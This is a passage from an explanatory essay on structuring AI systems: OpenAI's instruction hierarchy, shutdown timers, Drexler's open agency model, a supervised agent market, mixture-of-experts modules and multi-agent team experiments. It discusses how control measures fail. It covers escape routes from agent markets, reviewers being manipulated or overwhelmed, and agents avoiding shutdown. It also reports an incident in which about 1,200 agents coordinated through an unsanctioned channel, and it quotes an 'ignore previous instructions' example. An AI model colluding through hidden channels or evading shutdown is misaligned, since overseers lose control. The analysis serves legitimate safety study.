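| No authority | Web pages, quoted text, results from tools and the model's own messages | A line in an article telling the model to forward private emails |

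An instruction from a higher level overrides a conflicting one from a lower level, so a student who tells the maths tutor to ignore its previous instructions should still get a hint instead of the solution. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one, but if two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing. A developer or user can give some authority to material that normally has none, for instance by asking the model to follow the steps on a web page.

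OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions, whereas a company's ranks people. In a company, orders pass from one person to the next, but OpenAI's model receives every instruction directly, so no intermediate manager can distort it. The model also has several superiors at once, while each employee in Fayol's scalar chain has only one. It has to follow OpenAI's rules, a developer's instructions and a user's requests. The developer is usually absent, so the model has to infer what they would have wanted. Because rank belongs to the instruction rather than its author, OpenAI's own instructions can differ in rank. A user can never override its root rules, but can override its guidelines just by asking the model to talk like a pirate, for example.

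Employees who disobey may lose their jobs, but a model follows the ranking only as far as its training has taught it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the ranking. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec or teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it cannot cover every situation. The Spec therefore gives OpenAI, developers and users formal authority over a model, but testing is needed to find out how much real authority they have. OpenAI published a set of tests with this explanation.

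Capture at the top remains a danger. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had moved all the rules inside the chain of command, so whoever held the highest level could change the others. In the October version, root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, so someone who gained access to OpenAI's system messages could not legitimately use them to switch those rules off. Someone who could rewrite the Spec and retrain the model could still remove them. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text, a broad set of staff from different departments approves updates, and consensus is often possible. A group that works largely by agreement therefore writes the rules at the top of this chain of command.

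OpenAI also requires a model that works on its own to have an agreed scope, including a shutdown timer, and to stop when the time runs out unless someone confirms a new scope. The model must not try to avoid shutdown, and it needs authorisation to create sub-agents. It must ensure that any agents it delegates work to, and any agents they use in turn, obey requests to stop.

A stop request can reach only agents that somebody has kept track of. Suppose one agent delegates to ten others, each of which delegates to ten more, and every agent fails to record 1% of its delegations. A stop request passed down from the first agent would miss about two of the 110 others on average. A timer would stop those two as well, because it doesn't depend on a message arriving, but only when the time ran out and only if they obeyed it.

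### Separating plans, criticism and action

A designer can also limit what any one AI system controls. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing a large task among separate AI systems rather than giving it to a single agent that makes its own plans and carries them out. People would give a goal to several models, which would produce different plans. Other models would criticise and compare the plans and help people choose one. Separate agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, and further systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan.

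If a bakery used this method to open a new branch, no single AI system would choose the site, sign the lease and report whether the branch succeeded. A model that proposed a bad site would have to get it past critics, and the agent that signed the lease could not exceed its budget. Drexler expects the method to suit long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. For quick, narrow tasks such as driving, a single agent may be efficient and safe.

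The plan must also be clear enough for another system to carry out, so people are more likely to understand it. Drexler suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

One reader objected that people would make such a system too slow to defend against a hostile AI or to compete with faster products. Another replied that models could do most of the evaluation, and guessed that the extra checks would need 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware. That might be worthwhile for a company that would be liable for a disaster, but it is a serious expense for ordinary work. Having models do the evaluation also removes people from many of the decisions, which reduces the control that the design was meant to preserve.

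The first reader also worried that the whole system could go wrong even if each part mostly behaved well, because every part might push for a larger budget. The reply was that records would expose dishonest models, since each would face 10 to 20 others that shared little background with it. The evidence on shared errors makes this less reassuring. If three independent critics each miss a bad plan 20% of the time and all must approve, 0.8% of bad plans get through, compared with about 10% if the critics share half their judgements. Drexler asks for diverse critics, but he also allows one highly capable model to fill every role, which would probably make the critics' mistakes much more alike.

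The same reader asked what the proposal added to giving an organisation AI tools, and someone else wanted a more technical comparison with single agents. Drexler also assumed that language models produce text on request and do not pursue goals. Developers have since trained many models to carry out long tasks, so a model acting as planner or critic may have more persistent tendencies than he assumed. Separating the roles, as he proposed, could still limit any resulting damage, as long as the models do not cooperate against the people in charge.

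### Controlling a market of agents

Drexler describes a system that somebody designs, while *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers one that might form without a designer. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it. One agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assemble a report that none could have produced alone. If agents can find and hire each other, the network could gain such abilities without any developer having tested it as a whole.

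The researchers would let agents trade services in a controlled market with several layers of protection. Each agent would need a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, which would help with the problem of many hands and make it harder to gain influence by creating copies of an agent. Agents that take on high-risk work would have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found them malicious or negligent. The market would also have circuit breakers like those of a stock exchange. If transactions rose suddenly, it might first charge more for each one or slow down the busiest agents. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity.

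Under the proposed hybrid, agents would choose their own partners, but the market's operator could exclude them or stop them all. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI system, because transactions between agents are visible from outside, unlike a mind's internal processes. The argument is reasonable, but a visible transaction does not always reveal its purpose. They mention economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating with each other.

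They also acknowledge that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but that every channel to the outside is a possible escape route. People could check important actions, but a capable system might manipulate them or produce more requests than they could handle, leaving the reviewers with only formal authority. Safety checks also cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers were willing to pay more for certified safety.

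Tomašev's group notes that several layers of protection are much stronger than one only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. The plan also uses AI judges to decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts. If the judges and the agents are similar models, a mistake that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next. The operator also controls the register of identities and can halt the market, so anyone who captured the operator would gain much of the control held by a single authority at the top of a hierarchy.

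The proposal also depends on agents communicating only through channels that the operator can see. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had coordinated through an unsanctioned channel. An operator would therefore have to search for channels it had not provided. Pausing the market's transactions would not by itself stop agents that had found another way to work together.

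## What can be added to an AI system

Developers who build an AI system like a company, as suggested earlier, still have options that neither a company nor a brain has. They can train a larger version of a model and copy a trained model in minutes, while nobody can remake a brain at a larger size or copy a trained employee. They can add to a system in at least five ways: by training a larger model, putting new networks inside an existing one, running more copies, bringing in agents with different training or tools, or giving the agents a shared memory.

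### A larger model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers usually make a larger model by training a new, longer list from the beginning. This is the closest equivalent to growing a bigger brain. A larger model can be better at problems that nobody knows how to divide, because the whole model can work on each one.

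Developers can keep the old model running until the new one is ready, much as Minsky suggested for a growing brain. If the new model performs poorly, they can switch back, provided they kept the old file. But they have to recheck the instructions, tools and safety tests built for the old model with the new one, and if one part of the new model's training turns out to be a mistake, they cannot cleanly remove its effects.

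Training an existing model further is cheaper, but it can overwrite what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on maths examples alone, and its score on tests of chat fell from 48.9 to 15.7. When they mixed in general examples, the score fell only to 40.9.

The safest remedy is to retrain on everything, but the amount of data to process grows quickly. If developers add ten skills one at a time and retrain on all the skills so far each time, they process 55 skills' worth of data (1 + 2 + … + 10), compared with ten if they trained each skill separately.

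### How a router chooses experts

Separate training is useful only if the results can work together, and a design called a mixture of experts makes this possible. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other tokens, and then a feedforward network processes each token by itself. A mixture of experts has several feedforward networks in each layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them:

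1. The router holds one row of numbers for each expert. It multiplies the token's numbers by the matching numbers in each row and adds up the results, which gives every expert a score.
2. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
3. It keeps the few experts with the highest weights and skips the rest.
4. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds their outputs together in proportion to their weights.
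5. The next layer does the same with its own router and experts.

Suppose a general expert scores 2 for some token, a maths expert 1 and a poetry expert 0. Their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the router keeps two, the general and maths experts process the token and the poetry expert uses no computing time. (Some designs then rescale the two remaining weights to add up to 100%.)

Like the clerk who holds the key to the bakery's van, the router selects which experts process a token but doesn't control how they do it. Adding an expert adds only one row to the router in each layer. Unlike the brain's feeding and escape systems, the experts don't signal their own urgency, and the router scores them from the token alone.

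Developers normally train all the experts and the router together, and push the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that experts trained this way specialise in things like prepositions and definite articles, not in the kinds of subjects, such as medicine, that the name "expert" suggests. It also found that keeping only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject lowered scores on that subject by about ten percentage points.

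Losing a few experts often matters little. *RAZOR* (2026) analyses what happens when the router replaces a deleted expert with the next one in its ranking. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight experts active for a token, in one layer at a time. In the five early and middle layers tested, a next word that the model had given a 50% probability would typically still get at least 46%. In the last layer, it would get about 32%. Ordinary experts are therefore poor candidates for members, because many can be removed without the loss of any particular ability, and no small group of them can do a job alone.

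### FlexOlmo

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained expert modules separately and then joined them, so that organisations such as hospitals and newspapers could contribute to a model without handing over their data.

The method starts with a public model of seven billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the model's feedforward networks and places the copy beside the original, which makes a mixture of two experts. The owner then trains only the copy and its row in the router, using 50 billion tokens of private data, while everything from the public model stays frozen. All the new experts therefore learn to work with the same public expert, which helps them work with each other.

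Each router row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents, so the maths expert's row favours mathematical text from the start. Stacking these rows into a single router joins the experts. But each owner has compared its expert only with the public model, so training doesn't determine whether the maths or the code expert should get a token that suits both. Shi and colleagues subtracted a little from every new expert's score, so the router chooses the public expert in doubtful cases.

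The table shows average scores on 24 tasks for combinations of the public model with maths, code and educational experts.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Averaging the parameters of separately trained models | 39.6 |
| Averaging the predictions of separately trained models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, with no training after joining | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, after brief router training on public data | 47.8 |
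| Mixture trained on the pooled data, similar computing | 46.3 |
| Mixture trained on the pooled data, twice the computing | 51.5 |

Training beside the frozen public model made a large difference; a version without it scored only 38.8. The new experts helped most where the public model was weakest, raising the maths score from 8.1 to 50.7 and the coding score from 1.0 to 17.3. Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41% over the public model, though the averages in the table rise by only 30%.

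They then added four more experts, for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts, without having to change the existing ones. The new experts brought new abilities, and the score for writing poems reached 62.2, compared with 47.8 for the public model. Across the eight groups of tests used both times, the average fell by only 0.4 points, which is too small to mean much.

Removing an expert is just as simple. When Shi and colleagues took out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. No other expert had trained on the news data, so deleting the news expert removes what it learned. But nobody can recall copies that other people have already downloaded, and these may reveal some of the training data. When Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 maths documents, it reproduced the next passage almost exactly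 for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on the maths data.

FlexOlmo comes closer than anything in neuroscience to a brain that can take in new parts, but its experts all start as copies of the same networks, so they already share internal representations. An expert from an unrelated model would not share them, just as signals from one person's visual cortex would be meaningless to another person's brain.

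The joined model also gains knowledge without becoming able to focus on more things at once. Sotala and Valpola expected two joined brains to have a single focus, and a FlexOlmo model with eight experts likewise writes one token at a time in each conversation. Each added expert also increases the memory the model needs. The eight-expert model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for every token.

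### What the successors changed

Experts can be made much smaller by storing only a compressed version of the difference between each one and the public expert. Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) did this with FlexOlmo's experts in *FlexMoRE*, which cut the model from 33 billion parameters to 11 billion and raised its average score from 45.5 to 47.2. They chose each expert's size partly by its results on the same tests, which may have inflated the score. Experts had to be larger to do well on tests of reasoning than on tests of knowledge.

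Morrison and colleagues tried to add not just knowledge but new behaviour, such as using tools and refusing harmful requests. When they kept the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does, a tool-use expert scored 20.3 because the model could not learn the special tokens that mark a call to a tool. It scored 46.4 when they let some of those layers change. They therefore trained the shared layers along with each expert where necessary, averaged the altered versions when joining the experts, and trained a new router.

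The result scored 49.1 overall, compared with 31.3 for the original model and 50.5 for a model retrained on everything. A developer could also upgrade one expert at a time. Replacing the code expert raised the coding score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed every other category by less than two points. Adding experts lowered the chat score from the original model's 48.9 to 38.7, so Morrison and colleagues' claim that it does not degrade existing domains holds mainly for the skills they added. Upgrading the original model also means retraining every expert, because it is the interface they are all fitted to.

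Averaging the shared layers makes an expert harder to remove, because its parameters are part of the average. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (Fanì and Ersoy, 2026) gives a way to subtract them. If four experts have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a shared parameter, the average is 5. Removing the expert with the 8 gives (4 × 5 − 8) / 3 = 4, which is the average of the other three. The method calculates the router from running totals for each subject, so an expert's contribution can be added or subtracted there too. The other experts' totals may still depend on shared layers that included the removed expert, so removing it completely would mean recalculating those totals.

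Wang and colleagues instead trained all the experts together, but made every token in a document choose from the same limited pool. Groups of experts then came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics without anyone labelling the documents. Removing three quarters of the experts lowered performance by about one percentage point instead of ten. When they retrained one group and put it back, the whole model improved, though it did not match the retrained group working alone.

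Removable experts could also give developers more control. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. In one model, removing them reduced the score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, while the general knowledge score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%. Guessing would score about 25% on the dangerous knowledge test, which has four options per question.

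### Copies, and Patel's automated firm

Unlike an expert, a copy of a whole model can take on a job of its own. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that people think too much about how clever a single AI will be and too little about what many could do together. He imagines a company staffed entirely by AI systems that can do almost any human job. It could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar", named after Google's Sundar Pichai, would absorb what all the copies learned, and the company could spend $100 billion a year on computing for its decisions. Successful firms could then copy themselves, which human firms cannot do. Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly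 right.

Copying removes much of the extra work that a newcomer creates. In the earlier example of Brooks's law, four programmers with eight person-months of work left took on two people and finished in 2.2 months. Two copies that already had knowledge of the project would need no training. Dividing the work again would still add one person-month, so the six would have nine person-months of work and finish in 1.5 months. Tasks that must be done in sequence would take as long as before.

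However, a copy has the original's training but not its recent experience. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay on how models might keep learning, notes that what a model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. Someone can copy the text of the conversation too, but the copies will know different things as soon as they start different tasks. If one of ten copies learns that the mill closes early on Fridays, the other nine will keep ordering flour for Friday evening until they receive that information.

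Patel also expects copied managers to avoid conflicts of interest. If they shared one aim, they would have no reason to exaggerate as the branch managers in Alonso's model do. But sharing an aim does not give copies the same information. The two branches that shared a van already wanted the same thing, and they still did better when they phoned each other. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are poor checks on each other.

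Removing a copy is easy if the operator knows it exists, since the operator can shut it down and start another later. But the emails it sent and the changes it made to programs remain.

Spending more on the top decision-maker helps only if more thinking improves the decision. An AI owner could simulate a thousand plans for a new bakery and still have to open it to find out whether customers come. Patel accepts this and expects profits and losses to remain the test of internal plans.

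### Shared memory and merged knowledge

Copies can pass on recent experience through a shared memory, such as a folder of notes that all of them read and write. This doesn't require changing any model's parameters, but each agent needs instructions on what to record and when to check the notes. Ten copies that inform each other directly need 45 links, whereas a shared folder needs only ten. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares such notes to the summaries that models write when they run out of context, since both pass compressed information to a future instance. It predicts that sharing notes this way will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

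Compression loses detail, as Hayek observed of statistics, and the agents must also deal with notes that conflict or are out of date. A wrong note can mislead every copy of an agent at once. Deleting it does not undo the orders that agents have already placed because of it.

Patel expects AI copies to go beyond notes and exchange their internal representations directly, with almost no miscommunication. Even a small improvement in communication could matter a great deal, because in Williamson's model a slightly smaller loss at each handover makes a much larger firm profitable.

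The limited attention of whoever is at the top remains a problem. If 200,000 AI workers each wrote a 500-word report every day, they would produce 100 million words a day. According to the essay on continual learning, a model can hold hundreds of pages in view. If that means 500 pages of 500 words, the reports would be 400 times longer than the model could hold. Other agents would have to summarise them first, so whoever is at the top would again be working from the filtered reports that Patel hopes to abolish.

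The mega-Sundar could avoid this if it took in the copies' experience by changing its parameters. Simply averaging the copies' parameters is unreliable. When Morrison and colleagues averaged models after extensive separate training, the result scored 6.5 and barely functioned. Averaging models with less separate training gave a score of 36.9, compared with 31.3 for the original model. FlexOlmo avoids the problem by keeping its experts separate, but each expert needed 50 billion tokens of training data, far more than one copy would produce in a day's work. Patel suggests using explicit summaries or precise edits to the parameters instead of averaging.

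Merging what copies learn is therefore not yet routine. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected minds that can copy themselves and merge their learning to take another decade or two. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. The essay on continual learning suggests that learning through the parameters may be closer than people commonly assume. But mistakes learned this way would be harder to remove than a false note, which someone can delete, and a model that trains on its own false conclusion may build further errors on it.

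### Agents with different training or tools

A company can also add a different kind of agent, such as one trained on tax law or one with access to the bakery's ovens, without changing the other agents' parameters. Whatever assigns the work must learn what the new agent can do, when to use it and how to interpret its answers. The new agent helps most when it has information the others lack, such as an oven's actual temperature. To remove the agent, an operator withdraws its permissions and reassigns its work.

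Assigning work well is difficult. In one comparison, Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and send it to one of several separately trained models. The system scored 41.5 on maths with one model assigning the questions and 21.5 with another, although the same maths specialist was available both times. An orchestrator (an agent that divides a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results) can similarly fail to make good use of a capable new agent.

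### Agency in separate pieces

An addition can be just part of an agent. To act effectively, a system needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and some means of acting. People often get one of these from elsewhere, though they have all four themselves and are a natural model for AI agents. A driver who follows a navigation app supplies the goal and turns the wheel, while the app plans the route. An executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died.

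AI makes it easier to divide decision-making into separate parts. A bakery could write its goals in a document, track its situation through sales and oven data, ask one model for a plan and have other software place the orders. It could then replace the planner without changing the rest. If the new planner has no goals of its own, it would only help the owners get what they already want, unlike the third partner who joined them and changed the opening hours because he wanted something different.

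It is uncertain whether a powerful planner can be free of goals. People can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to steal anything, so planning does not require sharing the aim. But training a model to plan well across many tasks might also give it aims that distort its plans, and a developer could add such aims deliberately. Dividing the work also has a practical drawback, because someone has to describe the situation to the planner. If the description leaves out that the van is being repaired, even an otherwise excellent plan will fail to get the bread delivered.

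## Experiments comparing centralised and decentralised teams of AI agents

Messages between AI agents can leave out important information. For example, a planning agent might not be told that a delivery van is being repaired. Dividing work among agents therefore helps only if the benefits outweigh the effects of this lost information. This trade-off is hard to measure in a company, because the same year cannot be repeated with a different organisational structure. With AI agents, researchers can repeat the same task with the same model and change only which agents communicate with each other.

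### Five ways to arrange the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared centralised and decentralised teams of AI agents on a large scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They are not the Kim team that measured shared errors.) The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each model worked alone and in four kinds of team.

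| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the answer comes about | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent works through the task | – |
| Independent | Three agents report to an aggregator, never to each other | The aggregator joins the reports without comparing them | 58% |
| Decentralised | Each of three agents talks to both others | They debate for three rounds and settle on an answer | 263% |
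| Centralised | An orchestrator talks to each of three agents | The orchestrator assigns, checks and combines the work in up to five rounds | 285% |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised team, plus some direct exchange among the three | The orchestrator decides after the agents have also consulted each other | 515% |

The last column shows what the paper calls coordination overhead, which is the increase in turns over a single agent. A turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. The overhead includes turns spent working on the task as well as communicating, since independent agents exchange no messages and still took 58% more turns than a single agent.

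An orchestrator with three agents has three links, and so do three agents that all talk to each other. The main comparison therefore tests the effect of putting one agent in charge, but not the growth in links that makes communication burdensome in large groups of equals.

The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions, and matched their total reasoning at an average of 4,800 tokens per task. That works out at about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent, 170 for a centralised team and 110 for a hybrid team. However, the matching seems incomplete. According to the paper's appendix, the limit was ten steps for a single agent, 27 in total for a decentralised team and 45 in total for a centralised team. Centralised teams also succeeded about as often as single agents but had about a third as many successes per token, which suggests they used more tokens. If the teams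 did do more work, that may explain some of their gains, and it makes their losses look worse.

### Where teams helped

The table shows how often single agents succeeded, and how much higher or lower the teams' success rates were in relative terms.

| Task (benchmark) | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
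| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |
| Sequential planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can search the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can work out how its operations would change. Each can start without the others' results. A single agent has to go through the same sources one after another, and in the paper's example, it did not search widely enough.

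Centralised teams raised the success rate on these questions from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points. Independent agents, which did not communicate and whose reports nobody compared, reached about 55%. So around 20 of the 28 points came from having three agents search, and the orchestrator added the other eight.

The task mattered far more than whether the team was centralised. Centralised and decentralised teams were never more than about five percentage points apart on any benchmark, with centralised teams ahead on two and decentralised teams on four. The average effect of using a team, across all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team, was −0.3%, so a designer who knows nothing about the task has no reason to expect a team to help.

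### Three agents and one wall

PlanCraft takes place in the game Minecraft, where players make objects by following recipes. In an example from the paper, the task is to make a wall from a stone called diorite. A single agent looks up the recipe, which needs six blocks in a two-by-three pattern. It then moves the blocks to the crafting grid and crafts the wall, finishing in three turns.

The centralised team divided this job among three agents. The first researched the recipe, although looking it up is instantaneous. The second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third made the wall, which was the only necessary work.

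Splitting the job saved no time because each step depends on the one before. In terms of Amdahl's formula, nearly all of the work is sequential, so extra agents cannot speed it up. They also add work, because the first agent has to write down what it found and the third has to read it, whereas a single agent would already know the recipe it had looked up. With a fixed token budget, these messages leave fewer tokens for reasoning about the recipe.

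Independent agents did worst at planning, with a success rate of 17%. This may be partly because the aggregator joined their three plans end to end, which does not make a good plan. An aggregator that compared the plans might have picked out a correct one. The result is therefore weak evidence against having agents work separately and then vote.

### How teams go wrong

To classify the teams' mistakes, Kim and colleagues started from a 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which lists 14 ways that teams of language models fail. Kim's team sorted errors into three broad kinds: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and failure to check work. In a bakery, examples might be an order for flour that doesn't say how much, a driver who ignores a message that the mill is closed, and a manager who signs for a delivery without counting the sacks.

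An orchestrator helped most by reducing forgetting. Agents ignored something they had already established at a rate of 8.3% in centralised teams and 11.2% in decentralised ones, compared with 24.1% for independent agents and roughly 16% to 25% for single agents. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents were more common in hybrid teams (12.4%) than in centralised (1.8%) or decentralised ones (3.2%). Agents in a hybrid team receive messages from both the orchestrator and their peers, so they have more to reconcile.

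Checking does not always work, even when a team has agents assigned to it. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a team of five agents in which an explorer examined the task, a solver did it, a tester checked it and an approver gave a final verdict before a summariser finished. The approver could send work back to the tester or the solver. Using GPT-5-mini, it did so in only 19 of 257 attempts, although the team failed about two thirds of the time. The researchers suspect that later agents accept how earlier ones have framed the problem, so an approver has little reason to object once the solver and tester agree. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this approver had formal authority but very little real authority. Sander and colleagues recommend instructing such agents to look for faults, but they did not test this.

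### What the figures can support

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors are estimates, based on records of what the agents wrote, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't compare numbers of wrong answers, because single agents failed about 53% of the time on the four larger benchmarks, so a team could not have failed 17 times as often.

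The paper's factors for failed tasks are about 1.1 to 1.3. On the same four benchmarks, independent agents failed 63% of the time, 1.18 times as often as single agents. The records still suggest that an orchestrator catches mistakes that would otherwise spread, but someone who only wants a correct answer benefits much less than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

The researchers also fitted a formula to predict how well a configuration would do. It explains about 37% of the variation in success among configurations not used in the fitting. A simpler formula that uses only a model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measures such as overhead and error amplification add almost nothing to the prediction. One reason may be that the researchers gave each arrangement a single value for each measure across all benchmarks, which makes it very hard to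 tell the measures' effects apart.

Their best-known practical rule is that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But each score came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be off by 20 percentage points, and five of the 15 correct predictions depended on the result of a single task.

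The rule also has an exception in office work, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and decentralised teams still did better. The paper presents the rule as its most robust finding, but the estimate of whether teams help less as single agents improve is not statistically significant under the strictest checks (p = 0.105 when the analysis allows for the configurations coming from only six benchmarks). The result that remains significant under those checks is that tasks which are easy for single agents tend to be easy for teams too. It is still plausible that a team has less to add when one agent already does well, but 45% should not be treated as a precise limit.

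### Newer models

The models in the main comparison are now out of date. Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on web browsing, but developers have since released others.

| Model | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

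The best team for each model answered about half the questions correctly. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three on its own and gained the least from working in a team, which fits the idea of diminishing returns. The best team structure differed between the two Gemini models, even though they have the same score for general ability.

In the main study, the formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But for all three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would be best. A company that chose an arrangement using last year's models would be wise to test it again with newer ones.

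Some teams combined strong and weak models from the same company. In centralised teams, a weak orchestrator with strong agents scored higher than a strong orchestrator with weak agents. With Anthropic's models, the scores were 42% and 37%, and the other two companies' models showed the same pattern. The differences were only two to five percentage points, but they are evidence against always using the strongest model as the orchestrator. Apparently, a strong agent can do more with a mediocre instruction than a weak agent can do with a good one.

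### Larger teams

Kim and colleagues separately tested teams of up to nine agents using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked at a smaller size, and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents.

They also estimated how the number of turns grows with the number of agents, *n*:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

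This formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a budget of 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have about 30 tokens per turn, barely enough for a sentence. The researchers conclude that a fixed budget sets a hard limit of three or four agents. But they fitted the formula to average results for the five arrangements, so it mixes the effect of size with the effect of structure, and ten agents are well outside the range it was fitted to. Their result for Gemini 2.0 Flash also shows that a team can keep improving past four agents. And people who use more agents would normally increase the token budget too, as the software company Cursor has done when running hundreds of agents on one project.

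Sander and colleagues let the cost rise with the size of the team. Their agents worked in sequence on command-line tasks. Each agent read short summaries of earlier agents' work and could return work to an earlier stage. The experiment therefore tests longer chains of specialists and does not compare centralised and decentralised control.

| Agents | Success, GPT-5-mini | Success, GPT-5-nano | Tokens written by GPT-5-mini, single agent = 1 |
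|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 9.7% | 1 |
| 3 | 34.1% | 9.0% | 2 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 10.5% | 2.4 |
| 7 | 31.5% | 10.5% | 4.2 |

GPT-5-mini improved with up to five agents, while the weaker GPT-5-nano hardly changed. Extra checks are of little use when the tester cannot recognise a mistake. Performance fell at seven agents because teams of that size ran out of time on an average of 50 attempts per run of the 89 tasks, compared with about three for a single agent. With a longer time limit, performance might have peaked at a larger team size.

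The result was different in the study by Kim's team, where the same model, GPT-5-mini, solved 30% of 20 command-line tasks alone and 15% with an orchestrator. Small samples may explain some of the difference, and so may token budgets, since a team of five in Sander's experiment wrote 2.4 times as many tokens as one agent. It would be fairer to compare that team with a single agent given several attempts. Over three runs, single agents solved 38 of the 89 tasks (43%) at least once, more than the five agents solved in a typical run. But someone would have to recognise which attempt was right, and the testers and approvers were not very good at that.

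Adding agents did not make the results reliable either. Of the tasks that each kind of GPT-5-mini team solved at least once, fewer than half were solved in every run. Such inconsistent failures are much harder to plan around than failures that always occur on the same tasks.

### Settings between the two poles

Designers can also mix central control with local decisions. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents this mix as a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a controller plans the whole task, selects agents, reviews their work and can order them to redo it. At 1, whichever agent holds the task can do it, split it or pass it to another agent, and no agent directs the rest.

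Between these poles, a coordinator first divides the task into pieces. It then makes a weighted random choice for each piece, sending it either to the centralised system or to the decentralised one. The coordinator combines the results at the end. The setting *d* controls two things:

- Up to 0.5, the pieces are small and the chance of a piece going to the decentralised system is 2*d*.
- Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the chance is 2*d* − 1.

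At both 0.25 and 0.75, therefore, about half the pieces go to each system, but the pieces are larger at 0.75. The dial's effect also changes abruptly just above 0.5. At 0.5 every piece goes to the decentralised system, but at 0.5001 almost every piece goes to the centralised one.

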